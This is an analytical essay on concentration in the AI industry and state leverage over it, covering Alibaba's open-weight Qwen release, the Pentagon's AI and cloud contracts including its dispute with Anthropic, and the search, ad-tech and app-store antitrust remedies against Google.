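Chinese companies reach foreign users more easily with open-weight models. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its best model, and so gave up the control over access that OpenAI keeps for its best models. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can recall the downloaded copies, although the Chinese government could prevent the next release.

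Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 30 Nvidia H100 chips. Most businesses that want to use the model will have to rent computing from a cloud company. Alibaba can therefore give the model away and still earn money from running it. Other cloud companies can run it too, so Alibaba is giving up an advantage in models to compete in cloud, where it already leads the Chinese market.

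Open weights also make owning a model less important for everyone else. Tencent showed that a company with good distribution can use a competitor's model without needing permission. Chip designers can likewise adapt their products to an open model, and DeepSeek has released software tools that make Ascend easier for other developers to use. Together these companies can assemble a Chinese supply chain that none of them owns completely. Alibaba can stop releasing its weights, however. It kept the weights of some earlier Max models private, and if a future Qwen were far better than its competitors, charging for access might earn more than giving it away.

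### Ant Group and the limits of ownership

In autumn 2020 Ant was about to raise roughly $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share sale in history. In a speech on 24 October, Ma accused regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

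Regulators had a case against Ant. It arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but financed only about 2 per cent of the total itself, so banks and other investors would have borne most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant would have had to fund at least 30 yuan of a 100-yuan loan instead of about 2, so the same capital would have supported about one-fifteenth as much lending. Investors would have bought shares in a business that was about to become much less profitable. But regulators had known for years how Ant worked, and the timing suggested that Ma's speech mattered too.

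The consequences lasted for years. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for preventing merchants from selling on rival sites. Alibaba now spends about that much on equipment and buildings in a month. A restructuring announced in January 2023 cut Ma's share of the votes in Ant from more than half to about 6 per cent. Later that year Ant bought back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value before the listing failed.

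Founders' usual defences offered little protection against the state. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has special rights to nominate directors, which makes it hard for shareholders to replace the board but doesn't stop a regulator from withholding a licence. The state can also gain a voice with very few shares, whereas Musk needed billions of shares with ten votes each to secure his position at SpaceX. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

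In November 2023 Alibaba cancelled a separate listing of its cloud business, blaming American controls on chip exports. It now hopes to list its chip unit, T-Head, in Hong Kong. The Standard's *Alibaba plans to spin off chip unit T-Head* (2026) cited a report that the sale could raise $2 billion to $3 billion. The listing needs approval from China's securities regulator, which has recently become stricter about technology companies, according to UA.News' *Alibaba plans IPO of T-Head unit in Hong Kong*.

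### Whose power the layers add to

If the government can give the same order to all five companies, their separate market shares make power look more dispersed than it is. Alibaba's 38.1 per cent share of the AI cloud market adds about 1,450 to a concentration index, which is a reasonable measure of its power over prices. But when Beijing tells every company which chips to avoid or which answers a chatbot must not give, the companies behave more like a monopoly, which would score 10,000. Since 2023, companies have had to submit public chatbots to a government review that covers political content. Replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones also weakens Washington's veto over these companies but not Beijing's, so each layer they move from foreign to Chinese technology makes them less dependent on foreigners and easier for their own government to direct.

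One argument that the companies keep bargaining power is that Beijing needs them to succeed. Its pressure on technology companies after 2020 damaged investors' confidence, and it later softened its approach. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders, and a week later Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. Officials also depend on engineers to tell them what is possible. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, which officials had encouraged to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, went back to Nvidia's chips after repeated technical failures. Beijing also can't easily punish Huawei without damaging its plan to replace American chips.

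Most of this bargaining concerns money, timing and technical methods. There is much less evidence that a company could refuse a political order, such as a demand to censor its assistant or hand over information about a critic. Ma returned to public favour only after he had given up control of Ant.

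## Governments that depend on these companies' clouds

The Chinese government can give its technology companies orders that they have little power to refuse. In the United States, much of the government now runs on technology companies' computers. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) stores top-secret data in data centres that Amazon built and operates, and since May 2026 eight companies have had agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hosting this work could give the companies leverage over the state, but it could also give the state leverage over the companies and, through them, over everyone who uses their products. The extreme case is corporate-state fusion, in which the two depend on each other so heavily that outsiders cannot tell which is making the decisions.

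### How to recognise fusion

It is easy to allege that a company and a government have fused, so it helps to have tests that an outsider can apply. The exit test is whether the government could move its work to another supplier within a set time, such as a year, without stopping anything essential. The refusal test is whether the company could turn down a government request without losing unrelated business. The staff test is whether the company's employees still answer mainly to it, even if they hold government security clearances. The oversight test is whether legislators, courts and auditors can find out what the company has agreed to do.

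Many ordinary suppliers fail one or two of these four tests. The US Navy buys all its aircraft carriers from one shipyard in Virginia, which it could not replace in a year, and many of the yard's workers hold security clearances. But Congress votes in public on the money for each ship. The government has no quick replacement for SpaceX's rockets either. Large Chinese companies do worst on the refusal test. An arrangement that fails all four tests is in practice a fusion.

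### Inside a classified region

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a company runs as one unit. Customers reach an ordinary region over the internet, but a region for secret or top-secret work has its own buildings, computers and cables, and no internet connection. Government analysts use it from their own secure networks. The company can send only American citizens with security clearances to work there, and even routine software updates must pass an inspection before they enter the region.

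The Pentagon sorts its networks into Impact Levels. Level 6 handles secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A programme manager said in AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) that most of the work on the military's joint cloud contract is at level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified material, or level 6.

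The company's headquarters cannot look into an isolated classified region or switch it off remotely, but the company still owns the machines and employs the people who run them. Those people have to keep the government's secrets, even from most of their own managers. An engineer who thinks an agency is misusing the system can complain to a government inspector, but cannot describe the problem to an uncleared colleague or a newspaper. Classified regions do badly on the staff test by design, and Hadshar's argument that large undertakings need many people's consent is weaker there because few people know enough to withhold it.

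### From one supplier to several

| Year | Agreement | Suppliers | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CIA cloud for intelligence agencies | 1 | $600 million |
| 2019 | Pentagon cloud, cancelled in 2021 | 1 | $10 billion |
| 2020 | Later cloud contract for intelligence agencies | 5 | No published total; tens of billions expected |
| 2022 | Pentagon joint cloud | 4 | $9 billion, shared |
| 2025 | Pentagon work on frontier models | 4 | $200 million each |
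| 2026 | AI on the Pentagon's classified networks | 8 | Undisclosed |
| 2027 (planned) | Successor to the joint cloud | Undecided | $21.6 billion over ten years |

Amazon was the only company to win the CIA's 2013 cloud contract. By 2020 the intelligence agencies had added Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM as suppliers. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, later chose only Amazon for a separate contract worth up to $10 billion.

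The Pentagon also began with one supplier. It chose Microsoft in 2019, but Amazon and Oracle challenged the decision, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract after long delays. At that point only Amazon and Microsoft appeared able to meet its requirements, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon awards $9bn cloud contract to Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft* (2022). By December 2022 it had approved Google and Oracle as well. The four companies share a $9 billion spending ceiling, according to *Pentagon awards $9 bn in cloud computing deals to four firms* (2022), and compete for orders within it.

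The Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages the contract, asked for bids on the successor in September 2026. Only American hyperscalers can compete for the main part, although the agency plans separate tiers for smaller companies, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. In its *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025), the agency expected to award the successor contract between April and June 2027.

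These contracts give the Pentagon little financial hold over its suppliers. The successor's ceiling works out at $2.16 billion a year for all of them together, which Google Cloud alone now earns in less than a week. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing centres for American government customers. It planned to start building in 2026 and to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts to its top-secret, secret and other government regions. The $50 billion is more than twice the successor's total ceiling, so Amazon must expect a great deal of other government business. The investment also gives Amazon a reason to keep the government happy, because only government customers can use a centre built for top-secret work, though Amazon could move the chips elsewhere.

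The Pentagon can choose among four cloud suppliers when it buys, but it may still be unable to leave one of them quickly. If it ran 100 systems, each on a single cloud, and divided them equally among the four companies, a break with one company would stop 25 systems until engineers had moved them. Running every system on two clouds would prevent this but could cost nearly twice as much.

The Department of the Navy (2026) has begun buying from all four companies, partly to reduce its dependence on any one of them, and the successor contract includes requirements for moving data. But a large military system would probably need more than a year to move to another provider, since OpenAI seems to have taken longer than a year to move to Azure when it was still small.

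### Frontier models on military networks

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop military uses for their models. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a site for unclassified work, with Gemini as the first model, and then announced that it would add Grok and ChatGPT. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used the site in its first five months, according to Pentagon figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth (Warren 2026).

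In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to use Grok and OpenAI's models on classified networks, where Claude was already part of a military software system from Palantir, a data-analysis company. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection AI. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the agreements allow "lawful operational use". Some of the companies were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not say how much it would pay, if anything.

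The eight suppliers are not fully independent of one another. OpenAI relies on Microsoft and some of the others for computing and money. Reflection rents computing from SpaceX and has Nvidia as an investor. Warren noted that Reflection had yet to release a model by July. If Microsoft's classified region failed, several of the suppliers might fail with it.

The agreements also do badly on the oversight test. Warren sits on the Senate committee that oversees the military, yet she wrote in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the phrase about lawful use. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms and whether any had received terms that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but the wording of a contract is a modest request from a member of that committee. If her party takes control of Congress,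 as it was preparing to do at the end of the year, its committees could subpoena the contracts.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's case shows what can happen to a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms had always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

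In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed to drop most of the other restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told him that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and gave him three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Using the Act would imply that the military needed Anthropic's products, which is hard to reconcile with labelling the company a risk.

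Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement.

Hegseth's main argument was that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a critical product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The argument is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not Amodei, and because a commander needs to know before an operation whether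 the software will work.

But the veto was weaker than this suggests. A model inside a classified system is a fixed copy, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what soldiers asked it. The Pentagon had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic had only a contractual promise from its customer and control over the next version.

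Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in her case covered the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter because the 2018 law behind the designation covers the risk of manipulation by "any person". Although the Pentagon's copy was fixed, the judges reasoned that it would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape each one through training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's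 demands and risking the label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Judge Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) advised contractors that they had to remove Claude only if a contracting officer told them to in writing.

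In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

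The contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances. The full $200 million, spread over two years, equals about two days of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX for computing. The wider ban was much more dangerous, because many of Anthropic's customers also sell to the military. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On the refusal test, an American company can say no, but in this case Anthropic needed a court's help to keep its unrelated business.

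The Pentagon could not drop Anthropic immediately either. The day after the formal designation, the official who had called Anthropic hostile emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying they were "very close". The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September, almost seven months after the designation. On that timetable, the Pentagon could stop using Claude within a year, which it probably could not do with a large cloud system.

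By then the Pentagon had its eight other suppliers. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said the dispute had taught it that relying on one partner was "irresponsible". Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company considered unsafe, but did not stop the military from getting other models on broader terms. Those terms may also include limits. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater", but he runs a competitor, and outsiders cannot judge the safeguards without the full contract.

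### A German state leaves Microsoft

A further problem for foreign governments is that the American government can give orders to their suppliers. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The next month a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent.

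Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, announced in 2024 that 30,000 government employees would switch from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free package whose code anyone can inspect and change. By October 2025 the state had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email software, and by December almost 80 per cent of workplaces outside the tax offices had changed to LibreOffice. The government expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year.

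This exit was unusually easy because free programs that did the same job already existed, but most of it still took more than a year and a half. The state did not have to replace a frontier model or an AI data centre, for which Europe has few suppliers. Some other allies have become more dependent. Australia agreed in 2024 to pay Amazon at least A$2 billion for data centres to hold its top-secret intelligence.

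### What hosting gives each side

In September 2025 Microsoft stopped an Israeli military intelligence unit from using some of its cloud and AI services, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The decision shows that a cloud company can refuse service to a government, even on a matter of security. But the Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data out and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Governments can also use contracts to prevent such refusals. Israel's $1.2 billion cloud agreement with Google and Amazon reportedly forbids them to restrict how its agencies use the service.

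American officials have power over these companies partly because they decide which chips a company may export, which mergers to challenge and which employees receive clearances. A company with $50 billion of government data centres has more to lose from a dispute with the government than one that sells the same agency a copy of a model. Hosting government systems can therefore make a company easier for the government to command, even as it makes switching providers harder for the government.

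When a government can easily move its work between several suppliers, it has little to fear from a supplier's threats and less reason to force a reluctant supplier to stay. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. If the Pentagon had accepted and done nothing more, neither side would have had much power over the other. Classified clouds are harder to leave than the models that run on them, so they come closer to fusion.

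Competition is much less help against a government that wants to do something improper, because officials need only one willing supplier. If each company has an 80 per cent chance of refusing such a request, a government with one supplier has a 20 per cent chance of getting its way. With eight suppliers that decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, since real companies watch one another and may refuse together.

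A legal prohibition would apply whichever supplier a government chose. Warren pointed out in her letter that no law stops the American military from using lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

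## Whether courts can take an integrated company apart

A government that depends on a technology company can still sue it. If the company has broken competition law, a court can order a structural remedy, which makes the company sell or separate part of itself, or a conduct remedy, which changes how the company behaves but leaves it whole. For example, if a company's web browser favours its own search engine, a court could make the company sell the browser, or let it keep the browser but require it to offer other search engines.

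Making a company sell its browser removes the reason for the bad behaviour, because the new owner gains nothing by favouring the old owner's search engine unless the old owner pays for it. But a sale is hard to undo if it goes wrong. A conduct remedy is easier to adjust, but it leaves the company's incentives unchanged, so somebody has to supervise the company for years.

American courts have been wary of break-ups since 2001, when an appeals court set aside an order to split Microsoft in two. To win a break-up under that ruling, the government needs especially strong evidence that a company's unlawful conduct, and not just its good products, preserved its monopoly. Between December 2023 and April 2025, a jury and two judges decided in separate cases that Google held an illegal monopoly, but no court has ordered Google to sell anything in those cases.

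### The search monopoly

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results.

Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. Half of all American searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Another 20 per cent went through copies of Chrome, Google's browser, that people had downloaded themselves, which left 30 per cent open to competitors.

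Google also used the extra searches to improve its results. It learned from what people typed and clicked, especially from rare queries that a smaller search engine might never see. The better results gave Apple and the others a good reason to choose Google again. Google's share of searches rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to 89.2 per cent in 2020.

### What the government asked for

The Justice Department's first detailed proposal, in November 2024, would have made Google sell Chrome and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand to sell the AI stakes, saying it might have unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of new investments.

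The department still wanted Google to sell Chrome. Google would also have to sell Android if competition had not increased substantially after five years, unless it could show that owning Android had not contributed significantly to the problem. The department also wanted to end nearly all payments for defaults, make Google share data with competitors, and stop it from using Android or Gemini to favour its own search products. These rules would have lasted up to ten years.

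Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment in December. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome or the Gemini app, or require phone makers to install them to get the Play app store. Its default contracts can last only a year, which gives competitors a regular chance to bid. Google must also give approved competitors part of its search index (the database of web pages it draws results from) and some data on how people use its results. For a limited time, competitors can also buy Google's search results and show them as their own, an arrangement called syndication. The judgment lasts six years, and a committee of five technical experts helps enforce it.

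Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because Google's success also came from lawful causes, such as better results and heavy investment. He could not find that the illegal contracts explained enough of that success to justify a break-up. Google had also built Chrome itself, and the contracts had not involved its ownership of the browser. The case covered only the United States market, but more than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live elsewhere. He refused the Android request for similar reasons, and because the government had offered no evidence that a sale was feasible.

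He also rejected the request that Google give notice of its AI investments, because no acquisition or investment had been part of Google's offence. American law already requires companies to report large deals (those worth at least $126.4 million in 2025), so the notices would mainly have revealed smaller ones.

### Why Google can still pay for defaults

A ban on payments might have done more for competition than a structural remedy such as the sale of Chrome. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that selling Chrome would move about 7 per cent of searches to competitors, leaving Google with more than 80 per cent, while a payment ban would move up to 31 per cent. Mehta thought the larger figure too speculative because it assumed that phone makers and browser developers would switch to other search engines.

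Mehta refused to ban the payments mainly because a ban could harm the companies that receive them and, in turn, consumers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared losing the money could put Firefox out of business. A Samsung executive said his company might have to raise the prices of some products or remove features. A ban could also help Google, at least at first. Apple's services chief, Eddy Cue, testified that Apple would still choose Google because it was the best search engine. Google would then keep its place on the iPhone and save billions of dollars a year, which it could spend improving its products.

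The states that sued with the Justice Department reply that without a payment ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026). Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, also expects the limits on contracts to achieve little, because nobody can outbid Google. He has more hope for the requirements to share data and results. Mehta has said he would reconsider a payment ban if his other remedies did not restore competition.

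### How AI changed the judge's reasoning

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 remedies hearing, the first witness put it at the centre of the case. Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were asking chatbots instead.

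Mehta extended his remedies to AI to keep Google from using its dominance in search to win the chatbot market. The limits on contracts therefore cover the Gemini app, and OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies can apply for Google's data if they plan to compete with its search business.

But AI was also one of Mehta's reasons for restraint. Investors had once avoided search companies, but now they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI developers that might compete with Google for default placement. He thought this made it safer to let Google keep paying for that placement, and he did not want to put the company at a disadvantage in a new and competitive market.

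His evidence for this hope was mixed. He noted that Microsoft had added AI to Bing without, as far as he knew, gaining market share, and that Neeva, an AI search company, had closed because it could not reach enough users. Sharma points out that Apple chose Gemini for Siri soon after the final judgment. But this is only weak evidence that Google can pay for a place in every new product, because Apple is paying Google for Gemini.

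### A year without the data

The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, but competitors could not yet receive any data because the committee still had to settle prices, privacy protections and the tests competitors must pass. In May, when two committee seats were still empty, Mehta refused Google's request to suspend data sharing during its appeal. He reasoned that Google faced no immediate harm because sharing was months away, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

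At a hearing on 30 October, the judge expressed concern that the preparations were dragging on (Koenig, 2026). Google had complained that month that the government's proposed terms went beyond what he had ordered. In mid-November the committee told him that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking their use for grounding, according to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*. Grounding, which gives a chatbot current information from the web so that it does not have to rely on what it learned in training, is one of the most useful things an AI company can do with search results.

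If sharing begins in February 2027, competitors will have the data for five of the judgment's six years. They will still have to build their own systems, because syndication is limited. Sharma explains that they can use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of queries in the first year, and the limit is meant to fall after that.

Both sides have appealed. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google argues that it won its place "fair and square" and that nobody has shown its partners would otherwise have chosen a rival. It also wants the appeals court to bar AI companies from receiving the data, on the grounds that they are already growing extremely fast without its help. The government wants the court to uphold the finding of an illegal monopoly and consider banning payments for default placement (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend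 Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026).

The two sides jointly asked the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026. The court chose January instead, according to Perlman (2026) in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. That will be more than six years after the original lawsuit.

### The advertising exchange

Another government lawsuit concerned Google's software for selling advertising space on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's ad server offers the space to one or more exchanges, where advertisers bid for it. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX, which keeps 20 per cent of what advertisers pay.

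In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. Publishers needed DFP to get live bids from AdX. Google's rules had also let AdX bid before other exchanges, or after seeing their best offer, and had stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its competitors.

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning advertisement and, if those measures failed, possibly sell the rest of DFP. Brinkema refused all three requests on 2 September 2026, and the court unsealed her reasons two weeks later. According to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*, she wrote that structural remedies were "neither realistic nor needed" and that a lack of trust in Google could not justify a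 sale. Like Mehta, she found that the link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly was too weak. One lawful reason for AdX's success was the large number of advertisers that reached it through Google's own buying tool.

She had also doubted at trial that a suitable buyer existed. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reported her remark that an obvious candidate, Microsoft, would face its own competition review. Google could almost certainly have delayed a sale while it appealed, whereas conduct rules could start within a year.

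Google must instead end the tie between AdX and DFP and give competing ad servers live bids from AdX on the same terms as DFP. Publishers can set different minimum prices for different exchanges and take their data elsewhere. For each advertisement, Google must provide a file listing the candidate prices and why the winner won. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that a monitor with access to Google's staff, documents and source code will check compliance for six years. The government had asked for 15 years.

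The government's own expert estimated that one of these rules, ending the restriction on minimum prices, would by itself reduce AdX's fee from 20 to about 16.6 per cent, so a publisher would keep about $83.40 of every $100 that advertisers spent through AdX, compared with $80 now. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that the search and advertising rulings together change very little about Google's monopolies. She is right that Google keeps every asset, but she wrote before the rules had taken effect. Google has said it will appeal the finding against its publisher tools, and in September the Justice Department was still considering whether to appeal the refusal of a break-up.

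### App stores inside the app store

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued Google over its Android app store, Google Play, and won a unanimous jury verdict in December 2023. Epic did not ask for a break-up. In October 2024, Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry competing app stores inside Google Play and to give them access to its full catalogue of apps for three years.

Epic and Google later agreed on a milder arrangement and asked Donato to approve it. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist who advised the court, thought it was unlikely to help competing stores overcome Google's long head start in time (Tsai, 2026, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*). The companies withdrew the request in July 2026, but their separate agreement on lower fees remains (MacRumors, 2026, *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request*). Google Play began carrying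 competing stores on 22 July.

A store pays $5,000 a year for security reviews and must keep malware below 1 per cent of attempted installations. Apps appear in the new stores automatically unless their developers opt out, and the technology writer John Gruber, quoted by Tsai, guesses that the largest developers will. Google still collects its service fee when someone buys through one of these stores.

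At a hearing on 13 August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps". The results included Walmart but none of the new app stores. People who found one had to press "View" before they could install it, a step that ordinary apps do not require. Judge Donato gave Google a week to fix both problems and told it that a search should work even if it was "only 70 percent properly phrased", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*.

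The episode can support either side of the argument about conduct remedies. Google obeyed the order in a way that hid the competing stores, as critics of such remedies would expect. But a judge willing to check how the stores appeared on a phone could correct the problem in a week, faster than any break-up could.

### What the cases leave alone

| Case | Layer reached | Remedy sought | Remedy ordered | State in late 2026 |
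|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Distribution | Sale of Chrome; conditional sale of Android; end of default payments; data sharing | Limits on contracts; data sharing; syndication | Appeals due for argument in January 2027; data sharing in preparation |
| Advertising | None directly, but advertising helps to pay for all four | Sale of AdX; publication of auction code; conditional sale of DFP | End of the tie; equal access to bids; monitor | Google plans to appeal; Justice Department undecided in September |
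| Epic | Distribution | Competing stores in Google Play | Competing stores in Google Play for three years | In force since July 2026 |

None of these remedies applies to Google's TPUs, its cloud business or the Gemini models. Mehta's limits on contracts cover the Gemini app, but Google can still build Gemini into its own products. The government wanted to stop Google from using its ownership of Android to favour its search and AI products, and pointed out that Google had made Gemini the main AI agent in Chrome. Mehta found no legal or factual basis for this ban.

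The remedies are narrow because a remedy has to fit the offence, and the offences were narrow. The Sherman Act of 1890, which both government cases relied on, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but it does not forbid owning many layers. Courts rarely treat a company with less than half of a market as a monopolist, and Google has only about 14 per cent of the cloud market. In the imaginary economy where four companies each hold a quarter of every layer, none of them would be a monopolist, so this part of the law would give a court no reason to break them up.

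American law also seldom requires a company to supply its competitors. In the search case, several states complained that Google's tool for managing ad campaigns offered features for Google's ads that it lacked for Microsoft's. Mehta ruled that Google had no duty to help Microsoft. Anthropic would therefore probably struggle to make Google keep selling it TPUs after their contracts expired, even if Google stopped in order to help Gemini.

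Courts are more willing to order a sale when a company broke the law by buying another company, since they can undo the purchase. Mehta contrasted Google's case with that of the chemical company DuPont, which had illegally bought a large stake in General Motors and had to give it up after a 1961 Supreme Court ruling. A company that buys its layers, as Nvidia is doing with Hugging Face, therefore faces more risk of a break-up than one that builds them. But the purchase itself has to be illegal. Google bought the companies behind DFP and part of AdX, and Brinkema still refused to order a sale because she had not found those purchases unlawful on their own.

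### Could anyone separate Google's AI?

The practical argument against breaking up Google is that its products share infrastructure. Chrome relies on Google's systems for signing in, storing data and blocking attacks, and on private connections to other Google services for tasks such as translation. A computer scientist who testified for Google thought that rebuilding this for an independent Chrome would be "hard, if not impossible". Mehta concluded that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" and would probably leave people with a worse browser. Brinkema later applied Mehta's phrase to AdX.

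The government replied that a new owner could rebuild these systems or get access to Google's. Companies that sell a division often agree to keep running its computers until the buyer can manage alone. Most of the technical evidence also came from Google's own witnesses, who had reason to stress the difficulties, though they also knew the systems best. Another objection is that courts may reward companies for tangling their products together. Google combined its ad server and exchange on one platform in 2018, which made them harder to separate when the government later asked for a sale.

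Conduct remedies are complicated too. Google's search competitors were still waiting for data after a year of work on the remedy, and someone has to keep checking that the company complies as its products change. A sale is also difficult, but it only has to be done once, and the new owner then has its own reasons to compete.

Gemini might be easier to separate than Chrome in one respect, because Google already sells computing to outside AI developers. Anthropic trains frontier models on Google's TPUs without being part of Google, and an independent Gemini company could sign the same kind of contract. Google could then license Gemini for Search, as Apple does for Siri. It is harder to judge whether the chips could be separated from the cloud business. Google has recently sold TPU systems for customers' own data centres, which shows that outsiders can run the chips, but most TPUs still run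 in data centres designed around them.

The financial difficulties would be greater. An independent Gemini company would lose its first claim on Google's chips and the advertising revenue that now pays for its training. It might end up selling shares every year to cover its losses, as OpenAI does. It could also become a weaker competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make the market for models more concentrated.

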